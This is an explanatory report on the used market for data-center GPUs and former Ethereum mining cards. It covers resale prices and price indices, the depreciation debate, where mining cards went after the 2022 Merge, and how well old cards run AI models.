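Buyers of new hardware can face closer scrutiny than buyers of used hardware. *AI Compute Compliance in 2026*, from the reseller Viperatech, says the server maker reviews the buyer's documents and Nvidia may then ask for a live video meeting. Nvidia normally has no part in a used sale, even though US controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity", according to *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

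### Why prices are hard to know

Nearly every published price comes from a company with a commercial interest in the market. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* was published by HOBI, an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm that wants owners to hand over their retired equipment. Barkr, which published *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), values collateral for lenders and so gains when lenders feel safe accepting GPUs. The 2026 figures vary very widely.

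| Source | A100 | H100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | $1,900 (40 GB) | $18,500 | eBay listings for the A100, unspecified second-hand price for the H100; March |
| Standard Mobile Company | $2,800–4,500 | none given | Dealer's estimate, April |
| HOBI | none given | $15,000–20,000 | Reported range |
| Compute Exchange, via IntuitionLabs | $7,000–9,500 (80 GB) | $16,000–20,000 plug-in; $22,000–27,000 SXM | Suppliers' quotes and broker data, third quarter |
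| Stoa | $9,490 (80 GB) | $25,860 (SXM) | Displayed on its home page |
| Barkr | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 | Listings and its own deal data, April |

Some of the spread in prices reflects real differences in what is being sold. An 80-gigabyte A100 is worth more than a 40-gigabyte one, and a tested module in a complete server is worth more than a loose one. Barkr says eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single plug-in cards. Like CoreWeave, it places a higher value on hardware that is already installed and powered.

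But most of these numbers are asking prices, which tend to run high. Well-priced listings sell quickly while overpriced ones stay up for months, so a survey on any given day includes too many overpriced ones. Large deals go through brokers who publish nothing. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* describes a tracker of the median asking price of eight-GPU servers, including refurbished H100 servers, created because the firm found no public price lists.

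Published offers to buy are no more reliable. Maxicom advertises S$140,000 to S$220,000, roughly US$110,000 to $170,000, for a working Nvidia server with eight A100s. Core 4 Solutions was asking much less. Its price per eight A100s, servers included, was about $50,000 for the 40-gigabyte model in the eBay cluster and about $87,000 for the 80-gigabyte model in its separate cluster of 240. If all these prices were real, a buyer could resell Core 4's servers to Maxicom at a profit. Maxicom probably advertises a high price to attract sellers and lowers it after inspection.

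### Barkr's price index

Averaging the listings each month wouldn't solve the problem. If dealers list mostly A100s in May and mostly H100s in June, the average jumps even though no price has changed. A hedonic index avoids this by estimating separately how much of each price comes from the model, the condition and the month:

ln(price) = model effect + condition effect + month effect + error

The logarithm turns percentage changes into amounts that can be added. The index for a month is 100 × exp(that month's effect − the base month's effect). Suppose H100s rise from $24,000 in the base month to $26,400, and A100s from $8,000 to $8,800. Both increases are 10 percent, so the month effect rises by ln(1.1), about 0.095, and the index rises to 110 no matter how many of each model dealers list.

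Barkr's price index, set at 100 for July 2024, reached 118.2 in March 2026, its highest reading so far. It had dipped to 105.5 in December and rose 7.65 percent in March alone. Barkr says it adjusts for the GPU model but doesn't mention condition, and it gives neither the number of sales nor a margin of error. Canceled orders of Blackwell chips, many presumably unused, were reaching dealers around March. If unused stock of other models arrived with them, the index could have risen even if prices for the same model in the same condition hadn't changed.

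The reading seems to contradict reports that used H100s have lost most of their value. Philpot says they sold for as much as $50,000 at the height of the shortage in mid-2024. HOBI reports prices of $15,000 to $20,000, which are 60 to 70 percent below that peak.

The choice of base month explains some of the difference. Barkr dates the peak, at over $40,000, to late 2023, and an index that starts the following July leaves out any earlier fall. If H100 prices moved in line with the index, Barkr's March price of $25,000 to $30,000 implies about $21,000 to $25,000 in July 2024. That is about half of Philpot's figure for roughly the same time, so the $50,000 was probably what a few desperate buyers paid. The index also covers many models, so H100 prices could have fallen while others rose enough to lift the average.

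Barkr's method follows each model's own price, so it misses the gain to buyers when a much faster model arrives for a little more money. The 118.2 figure therefore doesn't mean that computing power became more expensive, either. The difference between the two measures can be large. Studying AI services instead of hardware, Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices fell about 7 percent a year when each service was followed separately, but about 40 percent a year when measured capability was held constant. The H100's own price is the right measure for a lender with a claim on a particular H100, but it would mislead someone who just wants computing power.

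### The dispute over depreciation

Resale prices also matter for judging how much profit the largest technology companies really make. A company that buys a GPU spreads the expense over the years it expects to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profit, although nothing real has changed.

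Around 2020, companies commonly assumed that servers would last three or four years. Microsoft and Alphabet now assume six. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, which cut its expenses for the year by $2.9 billion, while Amazon lowered its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Among the neoclouds, Philpot lists six years for CoreWeave, five for Lambda and four for Nebius.

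The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years is a realistic useful life for the equipment, and estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doubts that different useful lives are a sign of manipulation, because companies have different plans for the same equipment. A company that plans to sell its GPUs early should also subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost. If it buys an H100 for $30,000 and expects to sell it for $15,000 after three years, it should charge $5,000 a year, the same as it would over six years with no resale value. Burry's shorter useful life would therefore lead to much higher expenses only if used GPUs were nearly worthless after two or three years.

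Nvidia says that chips no longer suited to the most demanding training can move on to lighter work. Mihir Kshirsagar disputes this in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He argues that it works only if each group of buyers absorbs the last generation before the next one arrives, and Nvidia now releases a new one about every year. Nvidia sells over $115 billion of data-center hardware a year to a few very rich customers, and the companies that might buy it second-hand have far less money, so a glut would leave used chips without enough buyers. Kshirsagar compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year.

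Kshirsagar argued that the chain was already failing because rents in December 2025, at $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, barely covered running costs. That seems wrong, since Zeoli puts power and space for an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, which would leave most of the $1.35 even after allowing for staff and idle time.

Rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that another H100 rate had reached $3.28 by early September, up 22 percent in a month. Barkr was also wrong in April when it called the earlier fall in rents "structural rather than cyclical".

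Used prices offer a rough check on the useful lives assumed in companies' accounts. An H100 bought for $30,000 in September 2023 would have a book value of $15,000 after three years if depreciated over six years, and zero if depreciated over three. Used H100s were priced at $15,000 to $30,000 in 2026, so six years looks reasonable or even cautious. The evidence for the A100 is less clear. A 40-gigabyte A100 bought for $12,000 in March 2022 and depreciated over six years would have a book value of $4,000 in March 2026, which is more than twice the eBay price that Cao and colleagues found but less than half of Barkr's lowest figure.

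Neither result is strong evidence about the next few years. Rajgopal warns that the used market is so thin that a single snapshot can mislead in either direction. These snapshots come from a shortage, whereas Kshirsagar's argument is about a glut, which hasn't happened yet.

The V100 has lost almost all its value. It cost about $10,000 at launch, Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for 16-gigabyte V100s in May 2024, and by March 2026 the price was about $60. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to such prices in which GPUs lose value faster as they age. Barkr describes nearly the opposite, a loss of 30 to 40 percent in the first year followed by a plateau of two to four years. Cao and colleagues had no used prices for roughly the first three years, so their data can't rule out Barkr's early drop. Their curve looks too steep for the A100. Extended to May 2027, it gives a price of about $180, which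 is hard to believe while rental prices are rising and CoreWeave has a customer for its A100s into 2029.

Zeoli accepts the six-year depreciation period but objects to charging the same amount each year. In Zeoli's model, an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, brings in about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Equal charges of $6,667 a year therefore make the early years look too profitable. A standard method that charges more at the start would take $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the last. The distortion grows when most of a company's GPUs are young, as they are now. Zeoli assumes that rents stay near their 2026 level for the last three years. If they fell, an even larger share of the income would come early.

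Lenders already allow for this by having borrowers repay GPU loans within three to five years. They may be less careful in estimating what they could recover after a default. Barkr says that valuations often don't lower the forced-sale price to account for the US law that bars Chinese companies from bidding.

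## The sale of mining cards around Ethereum's 2022 change

Kshirsagar fears a sudden glut of used accelerators, and a similar glut nearly happened with gaming cards. When Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, the owners of probably 15 to 20 million graphics cards lost their main source of income from them within minutes. The owners had months of warning. Many people expected a flood of cheap used cards, and prices did collapse, though mostly before that day.

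### The Merge and the end of mining income

Ethereum's developers had planned since the network began in 2015 to abandon proof-of-work, a change they called the Merge. According to the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute's *The Merge* (2022), the software would switch over when the network's total difficulty reached a chosen number. That happened early on 15 September 2022. The last proof-of-work block was mined by f2pool, a mining pool whose members combine their computing power and share the income, according to its *PoW Round-up* (2022).

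Nine days earlier, by CCRI's figures, Ethereum miners were earning about $22.2 million a day, more than Bitcoin miners. When that income stopped, they could switch their cards to another coin in minutes, but the other coins that suited graphics cards were much smaller. A proof-of-work network pays out roughly the same number of coins each day no matter how many miners take part, so

a card's daily income = value of the network's daily payout × card's speed ÷ total speed of all miners

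When Ethereum's miners moved to these networks, total computing power jumped while the total payout stayed about the same. Some went to ETHW, a copy of Ethereum that miners launched to keep mining. Haig reported in *More Than 80% of Ethereum Miners Pull the Plug After Merge* in late September that ETHW had 5 percent of Ethereum's old computing power but paid only 0.7 percent of Ethereum's old rewards, about $144,500 a day. Each unit of computing power therefore earned 86 percent less than it had on Ethereum.

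After Ethereum's Merge in 2022, GPU mining soon earned too little to pay for its electricity. Tom's Hardware, in *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), tested an RTX 3090 on the day of the Merge. The card had been grossing about $2.80 a day. After the Merge, the best-paying coin its mining software could find earned 65 cents a day, while the computer used 96 cents' worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With careful tuning and a different coin, the card might still have made a profit of 70 cents a day, but *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported that such profits had vanished a day later.

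Cheap electricity didn't make mining profitable. In Bloomberg's *Ether Miners Are Piling Up Losses As 'Merge' Shifts Them to Altcoins* (2022), Ethan Vera, chief operations officer of the mining company Luxor, estimated that even the best operators mining Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum, had gross margins of minus 30 to 40 percent. He said in The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* that as many as 20 to 30 percent of miners shut down at once.

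### How many cards were mining?

Nobody kept a list of mining cards, so estimates start from Ethereum's hash rate, the number of guesses that all its miners together made per second. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, explains that even this figure is indirect. The network publishes its difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to add a block. Dividing the difficulty by the time between blocks, about 13 seconds, gives the hash rate. Two widely used trackers differed by only 5 to 8 percent in the later years, so this part of the estimate is fairly solid. The next step is

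number of cards = network hash rate ÷ average hash rate of one card

Just before the Merge, Ethereum's network ran at about 900 terahashes per second, or 900 million megahashes (a megahash is a million guesses). If the average card ran at 60 megahashes per second, about the speed of an RTX 3070, the network had about 15 million cards.

The typical mining card is much harder to identify. Tom's Hardware calculated that 9.5 million RTX 3080s could have supplied all of the network's computing power, but thought the real number of cards was closer to 20 million because many miners used older and slower ones. Marro and Donno, in *Green NFTs* (2022), chose the RX 590, an AMD card from 2018, as typical.

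Another way is to work from electricity use. McDonald puts a typical card's consumption at 121 watts, including losses in the power supply. In *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*, Harper and Vera (2022) estimated from Luxor's business data that miners used an average of 2.55 joules per megahash. A 121-watt card at that efficiency computes about 47 megahashes per second.

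| Assumed average card | Megahashes per second | Cards needed for 900 terahashes |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 95 | 9.5 million |
| RTX 3070 | 60 | 15 million |
| 121-watt card at Luxor's average efficiency | 47 | 19 million |
| Average implied by Tom's Hardware's estimate | 45 | 20 million |
| RX 590 | 27 | 33 million |

The top and bottom rows are both unlikely. In November 2021, the mining software HiveOS reported that 45 percent of the GPUs it managed were AMD models, and a third of those were the 8-gigabyte RX 580, a card from 2017. About one in seven of the GPUs was therefore an RX 580, which is much slower than an RTX 3080. But miners had also bought millions of newer cards since late 2020, so the RX 590 is too slow to be the average.

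CCRI estimated that the network used 2,565 megawatts of electricity, which is equivalent to about 21 million cards at 121 watts each. This only weakly supports the 20 million figure because CCRI started from the same hash rate and also had to guess which hardware miners used. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had the same difficulty. It listed almost 100 mining devices but found no reliable data on their market shares, so it gave every profitable model equal weight. Some of those devices were purpose-built Ethereum machines, which count toward the hash rate but aren't graphics cards.

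Spending gives a more independent check on the number of cards. The used-hardware dealer Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in about a year and a half. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* (2022) divided that by average card prices and got 14.2 million cards bought between late 2020 and early 2022. Miners also had older cards, which would raise the total, but they may have paid above-average prices for the new ones, which would lower it. A fleet of 15 to 20 million cards fits this evidence reasonably well. Two days after the Merge, Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) gave the 20 million figure as fact, without its earlier qualifications.

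### Card prices before and after the Merge

The best public price record is Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), which tracks average eBay sale prices for the RTX 3080 and the RX 5700 XT, an older AMD card that miners particularly liked.

| Period | RTX 3080 | RX 5700 XT |
|---|---|---|
| Late April to mid-May 2021 | $2,235 | not listed |
| Spring 2022 | $1,114 | not listed |
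| August 2022 | $665 | $276 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $609 | $218 |
| All of September 2022 | $585 | $206 |
| October 2022 | $562 | $177 |
| November 2022 | $594 | $167 |

The RTX 3080's price fell $1,673 from its 2021 high to its low in October 2022. 94 percent of that drop had occurred by August, before Ethereum's Merge.

GPU prices began to fall in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining and cryptocurrency prices dropped. *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022) found that Ethereum mining income per unit of computing power fell 47 percent from May to June 2021. The price of the RTX 3080 fell 11 percent in June and another 16 percent in July.

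Card prices fell quickly again in early 2022. Ten major models lost 7.4 percent in January, 9.5 percent in February and 12 percent in March, according to CoinDesk's *GPUs Get Cheaper as Ethereum's Switch to Proof-of-Stake Gets Closer* (2022). Developers were testing the Merge by then, but ether was also losing value, and shoppers in China and Europe were buying less, which left sellers with excess stock. In June, Bitcoin and ether reached their lowest prices since January 2021, and Tom's Hardware recorded another monthly drop in card prices.

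These causes are hard to separate because miners could see the Merge coming. Harper noticed that card prices kept falling through the summer of 2022 even while mining income recovered, and knew of many miners who had sold early. The Merge caused those sales, even though they came before it. But gamers also had reason to put off buying, since Nvidia was about to release its RTX 40 cards.

The average price of an RTX 3080 on eBay fell only about 5 percent after the Merge. Tom's Hardware counted 402 sold from 1 to 14 September, at the average of $609 given in *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, and 1,520 sold in the whole month, at $585. The 1,118 sold after the Merge must therefore have averaged about $576. Tom's Hardware thought much of the month's decline came shortly after Nvidia announced the RTX 40 series on 20 September. Sales rose from 29 a day before the Merge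 to 70 a day after it, more than doubling unless the early count missed some sales.

The RX 5700 XT did much worse, losing 39 percent of its price between August and November. The RTX 2070, an Nvidia card of similar age that cost about the same in August, lost 21 percent. The difference of 18 percentage points is a rough estimate of the Merge's effect on a card whose price depended heavily on miners. It may be too low, since some miners also owned RTX 2070s. Much of the RX 5700 XT's fall came in the first two weeks of September, when its price was already 21 percent below its August average.

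Harper's main forecast was that prices would fall another 25 percent by the end of 2022. In November the RX 5700 XT sold for 23 percent less than just before the Merge, but the RTX 3080 sold for only 2 percent less. Tom's Hardware reported that month, in *Retail Nvidia RTX 30-Series GPU Prices Are on the Rise*, that new RTX 30 cards were becoming more expensive in shops. The new RTX 40 cards were so expensive that the better RTX 30 cards remained attractive, while the older RX 5700 XT had little appeal beyond its low price.

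Prices also fell steeply in China. For *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'*, Ann Cao interviewed merchants at a Shanghai electronics market a week after the Merge. A shopkeeper named Peng said the RTX 3080 had dropped from about 8,000 yuan ($1,140) to 5,000 yuan in three months. This 37 percent fall is similar to the card's 40 percent fall on eBay between the spring and August. Peng may have been quoting prices for new cards, and also blamed the pandemic for keeping customers away.

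Another merchant, Liu, had a customer who paid 9,400 yuan for an RTX 3080 in late 2021 and later had to sell it for less than half that. That version wasn't suitable for mining, so miners leaving the market can't have directly caused the price drop. Their departure may still have contributed indirectly, because gamers had been paying more for cards miners didn't want while miners bought up the others.

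### Where the cards went

Some cards kept mining other coins. A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera calculated how much of Ethereum's computing power those coins could support, assuming equipment of average efficiency and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. They found that Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo could take on 139 of Ethereum's 874 terahashes per second, or about 16 percent, before the average miner's gross profit reached zero. Harper's estimate of the long-run share comes from this calculation.

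The 16 percent is a forecast of where mining would stop being profitable, not a count of cards, and it turned out to be fairly close. On the day of the Merge, Ethan Vera estimated that about 25 percent of Ethereum's computing power had initially moved to other coins. Four weeks later the share was 23.3 percent and falling, according to an online tally by someone using the name RxBrad, quoted in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022). Miners had switched off the equivalent of 232,000 RTX 3070s in the latest week. By November the share was under 20 percent, according to *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (CoinDesk, 2022).

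Many miners who continued after the change were losing money. RxBrad found no coin that was profitable to mine with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some of these miners hoped the coins they mined would rise in value. Other miners had already recovered the cost of their cards and stopped.

If 16 percent of a fleet of 15 to 20 million cards kept mining, 13 to 17 million needed another use. A home miner with one card could go back to playing games on it, but few of the cards belonged to one-card miners. McDonald found that machines slow enough to contain a single card made up 31 percent of those on one mining pool but supplied only 3 percent of its computing power. Nearly three-quarters of the power came from machines that typically had around six cards. Hardly any household needs six graphics cards, so most of the fleet had to be sold or sit idle.

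Larger miners also had reason to clear out their cards because they could use the same buildings and power connections for Bitcoin machines. In the weeks after the Merge, some Bitcoin miners plugged in equipment they had lacked space for. Ethan Vera estimated that this equipment made up about 4 percent of Bitcoin's computing power within two weeks.

Gamers were the obvious buyers, and the rise in eBay sales suggests that many bought cards. Internet cafes bought cards too, and some sold cards they had used to mine on their gaming computers while the pandemic kept customers away. Refurbishers cleaned the cards they resold, which made mining cards harder to recognize. The cheapest cards were hardly worth reselling. A 4-gigabyte RX 5500 XT sold for only $99 in October 2022, and shipping and testing would have used up much of that. Owners probably scrapped many even older cards. None of these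 groups published totals for the cards they handled.

Many cards may not have been sold. In April 2022, almost a year after China's crackdown on mining, a sales representative at a Chinese reseller of mining equipment told CoinDesk that owners had sold only 20 to 30 percent of the equipment in the country. Most of the equipment that reached the Chinese market was for mining Bitcoin, so the figure may not apply to graphics cards. But it suggests that miners can hold on to idle hardware for a long time, hoping for a better price.

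### Miners that turned to AI

A few mining companies kept their cards and rented them out. CoreWeave started in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. After cryptocurrency prices crashed, it changed its name and raised money to buy as many GPUs as possible from struggling miners, according to The New York Times' *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025). It was therefore a large buyer of used mining cards in 2019, three years before the Merge.

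CoreWeave's old mining cards gave it a start in cloud computing, but renting them out can't explain its later size. Ethereum mining brought in $9.7 million of the company's $15.8 million revenue in 2022, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). An RTX 3080 grossed about $2.30 a day just before the Merge and more earlier that year, so CoreWeave was probably mining with the equivalent of 16,000 RTX 3080s at most. Renting out that many cards day and night at 50 cents an hour would bring in $70 million a year, compared with CoreWeave's revenue of $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024.

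Nearly all of that growth must have come from new hardware. CoreWeave began investing heavily in H100s in the summer of 2022, before the Merge, according to Wikipedia. Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud* reports that the company kept some older models for customers who wanted a lower price, but Lockwood notes that it buys its GPU clusters from companies like Dell.

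Hive, a Canadian company that had been one of the largest listed Ethereum miners, reused more of its old cards. At first it ran software that switched them to whichever coin paid best, and it exchanged the proceeds for bitcoin. By mid-2023 it was presenting its 38,000 Nvidia cards as a source of AI revenue, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*.

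Hive had to move the cards into different computers first. A mining machine needs only enough other hardware to keep its GPUs running, and in McDonald's study that hardware used as little as 20 watts in an efficient machine. Customers renting GPUs also need fast processors and storage, so Hive ordered $6 million worth of servers that hold ten cards each. If a server cost $20,000 without GPUs, the order would hold 3,000 cards, or 8 percent of the fleet.

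Hive's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, hoped that the computing business, which was then earning just over $1 million a year, would eventually bring in $100 million a year. Each of the existing cards would have had to earn 30 cents an hour around the clock to reach that figure. Hive later also bought new H100s and H200s.

Most miners couldn't follow either company. Vera told Bloomberg that they lacked the size and the kind of business needed to sell computing services. Many of their cards also had too little memory for much AI work.

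### Why nobody can trace the cards

Every graphics card has a serial number, but no registry recorded who owned each card. Mining pools had only the names that miners gave their machines. McDonald collected about 200,000 of these names a day from one pool, and only around 8,000 contained any hint of the hardware. One was "moneta_3060Ti_1", presumably a machine with an RTX 3060 Ti. Nothing linked the names to later sales, and the pool kept old names on its list after miners had retired the hardware.

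Nvidia also knew little about where its cards were. It reported $526 million in sales of cards made only for mining. McDonald estimates that these could supply about 28 terahashes per second, or 3 percent of the network's hash rate just before the Merge. Miners bought many of their other cards as ordinary gaming models, sometimes from shops like Peng's in Shanghai. Peng recalled people from mining companies buying every card in the store with cash.

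Public sales data show little of what happened to mining cards after Ethereum's change. In October 2022, Tom's Hardware counted about 18,500 eBay sales of the models it tracked, excluding the new RTX 4090. At that rate, eBay would need more than 50 years to sell 13 million cards. The count omitted some common mining cards, including the RX 580, and other marketplaces were also active. Even so, nearly all the mining cards remain unaccounted for. Prices don't show where they went either, because the RTX 3080's price recovery in November could mean that gamers had bought millions of mining cards or that miners had left millions in storage.

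## What old data-center GPUs and mining cards can do for AI

How useful a former mining card or retired accelerator is for AI depends mainly on its memory size, its memory bandwidth, its link to other cards, and the number formats and software it supports.

### Memory, links and software

Memory size determines which models a card can hold. A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, and

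memory for the weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer bits, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs 35 gigabytes.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the GPU must read every weight it uses to produce each one. For a single user, therefore,

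highest possible tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights used

A server with many users can read the weights once and use them to compute every user's next token. Arithmetic speed then matters more, as it does when a model processes a long prompt.

The V100's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, handle only one 16-bit format. The A100 added BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range that most recent models use. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, built-in 4-bit formats arrived with the Blackwell generation. An older card can still store weights at 4 bits and expand them to 16 bits for each calculation, which saves memory but does not reduce the arithmetic.

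The newest versions of CUDA no longer support the V100, although NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* promises a compatible driver until mid-2028. PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, is also phasing out the V100. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that its developers couldn't keep supporting the V100 and still update an NVIDIA library that PyTorch relies on. By release 2.12, only a legacy build still worked with the V100, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*.

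The table compares common mining cards with three generations of accelerators. It includes the CMP 170HX, which Nvidia made only for mining. Link speeds are totals for both directions, and the accelerator figures are for the SXM versions.

| Card | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Link (GB/s) | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Power limit (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 8 | 448 | 64 | 32 | 200 |
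| RTX 3080 | 10 | 760 | 64 | 60 | 320 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 936 | 113, in pairs | 71 | 350 |
| CMP 170HX, as sold | 8 | 1,493 | 2 | 6 | 250 |
| V100 | 16 or 32 | 900 | 300 | 125 | 300 |
| A100 | 40 or 80 | 1,555 or 2,039 | 600 | 312 | 400 |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 989 | 700 |

The speeds are theoretical maximums, except for the CMP 170HX's arithmetic speed, which Xing measured in PyTorch (*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, 2025).

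### Fitting a 70-billion-parameter model

A running model needs memory for the conversation so far as well as for its weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, a widely used open model, each token of conversation takes about a third of a megabyte. Setting aside 7 gigabytes for the conversation and other working memory leaves room for up to about 20,000 tokens. With the weights stored at 4 bits each, the total is 42 gigabytes.

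| Card | Cards needed | Highest possible speed for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 6 | 13 |
| RTX 3080 | 5 | 22 |
| RTX 3090 | 2 | 27 |
| CMP 170HX, as sold | 6 | 43 |
| V100, 16 GB | 3 | 26 |
| V100, 32 GB | 2 | 26 |
| A100, 40 GB | 2 | 44 |
| A100, 80 GB | 1 | 58 |
| H100 | 1 | 96 |

Each speed assumes that the cards work one after another, so adding cards adds memory but doesn't make the model faster. Six RTX 3060 Tis would barely hold the model, because its 80 layers don't divide evenly by six and a card with 14 layers would have only about 0.6 gigabytes free. A single 40-gigabyte A100 would be enough for an owner who accepts shorter conversations.

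Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, need much less from the GPU. They have many blocks of weights but use only a few for each token, so an owner can keep most of the blocks in the computer's ordinary memory. In *llama.cpp's MoE Cache on a 3060*, Bartlett (2026) ran a 35-billion-parameter model, with about 3 billion parameters active at a time, on a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060. It generated about 37 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read.

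### From mining rig to AI server

A typical mining rig is an open frame with six or more graphics cards and the cheapest computer that will run them. That computer may have a two-core processor, a few gigabytes of memory and a home internet connection. Each card usually connects through a riser cable with one PCI Express lane instead of the normal 16. The narrow connection doesn't slow mining because the cards never need to exchange results.

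A buyer who wants to run AI models on a used mining rig can keep the cards and perhaps the power supplies. The buyer needs to replace the motherboard and processor with ones that give each card at least four PCIe lanes, and preferably 16. The new computer also needs far more memory, a fast disk for the models and, if several machines will share a job, a proper network.

The effect of the narrow connections depends on how the owner splits the model. With pipeline parallelism, each card holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next card. With tensor parallelism, the cards split every layer and work on it at the same time. This can be faster, but the cards must combine their results about twice per layer.

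For Llama 3.1 70B, each result is about 16 kilobytes per token. In a pipeline, a 4,000-token prompt sends about 65 megabytes from one card to the next. Under tensor parallelism, where two cards share every layer, the same prompt sends roughly 10 gigabytes between them. A single PCI Express lane from the RTX 30 era carries at most 1 to 2 gigabytes a second, which would leave the cards idle for several seconds under tensor parallelism, though a pipeline can still work well.

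### Nvidia's mining-only cards

In 2021 Nvidia began selling a line of mining-only cards, called CMP, so that miners would leave its gaming cards to gamers. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, uses the same silicon as the A100 but has 70 active computing blocks instead of 108. It cost $4,000 to $5,000 new.

niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, by a programmer who bought one for physics simulations, documents what Nvidia cut back. The card had only 8 gigabytes of usable memory and no NVLink. Its connection to the computer moved 0.85 gigabytes a second, and its tensor cores seemed to do nothing. Nvidia left the memory bandwidth intact because Ethereum mining depended on it.

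Nvidia also slowed an instruction called fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in one step. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these operations, but mining uses whole-number arithmetic, so the restriction severely slowed AI software without affecting miners. At 32-bit precision the card performed 0.39 trillion operations a second, about 1/32 of what the hardware should reach. When niconiconi used software that multiplied and added separately, the speed rose to 6.2 trillion, and a fluid simulation limited mainly by memory bandwidth ran 90 percent as fast as on an A100.

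AI models benefited less. Xing tested a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared the results with A100 speeds scaled down for the 170HX's hardware. The card generated text at 39 to 78 percent of the expected speed. It processed prompts at only 14 to 45 percent, even with the slow instruction avoided.

In 2026 hobbyists removed several of these limits. The missing memory was already on the card, and in August *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that new software could increase usable memory from 8 gigabytes to 64 on some cards and from 10 to 40 on others. In November *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) reported that someone had reached 80 gigabytes, but the claim that the card then beats an A100 rests on one benchmark.

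The most detailed tests of restored cards appear in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. In July an anonymous tester rented eight 64-gigabyte cards and measured 163 trillion 16-bit operations a second on each, about half the A100's rated speed. One card ran a 72-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and generated 27.3 tokens a second, about two-thirds of the limit set by its bandwidth. It also produced images and video 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as an RTX 3090.

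The slow links between cards still limited speed. Two cards processed a 4,000-token prompt in under 4 seconds as a pipeline, but took almost 10 seconds when they shared every layer. With pipelining, all eight cards ran a 744-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens a second. These cards also work with newer software than the V100 does. Another poster in the thread notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, doesn't support common 4-bit methods on V100s.

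Restored cards are too scarce to add much to a country's computing power. Xing hoped that old mining cards could ease China's shortage of AI chips, and estimated that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 CMP 170HXs by guessing how mining-card revenue was split among models. At the restored speed, all of those cards would equal about 2,000 to 6,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have at least 100 times as much computing power.

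### A cluster built from discarded V100s

The most complete test of old accelerators is DumpsterCluster, a second-hand cluster that Cao and colleagues ran for a year. It has 16 servers holding 128 V100s, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. NVLink connects the GPUs within a server in groups of four. The cluster cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, when the price of the GPUs had fallen to $50 to $60 each. A new server with eight B200s cost $600,000.

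The team wrote its own software for serving models. Most serving software uses tensor parallelism within a server, which suits fast links between GPUs. DumpsterCluster uses pipeline parallelism instead, with as little as one layer of a model on each GPU. The servers' CPUs move results between GPUs while the GPUs work on something else, so the GPUs are rarely idle. Each link needs to carry only about 3 gigabytes a second.

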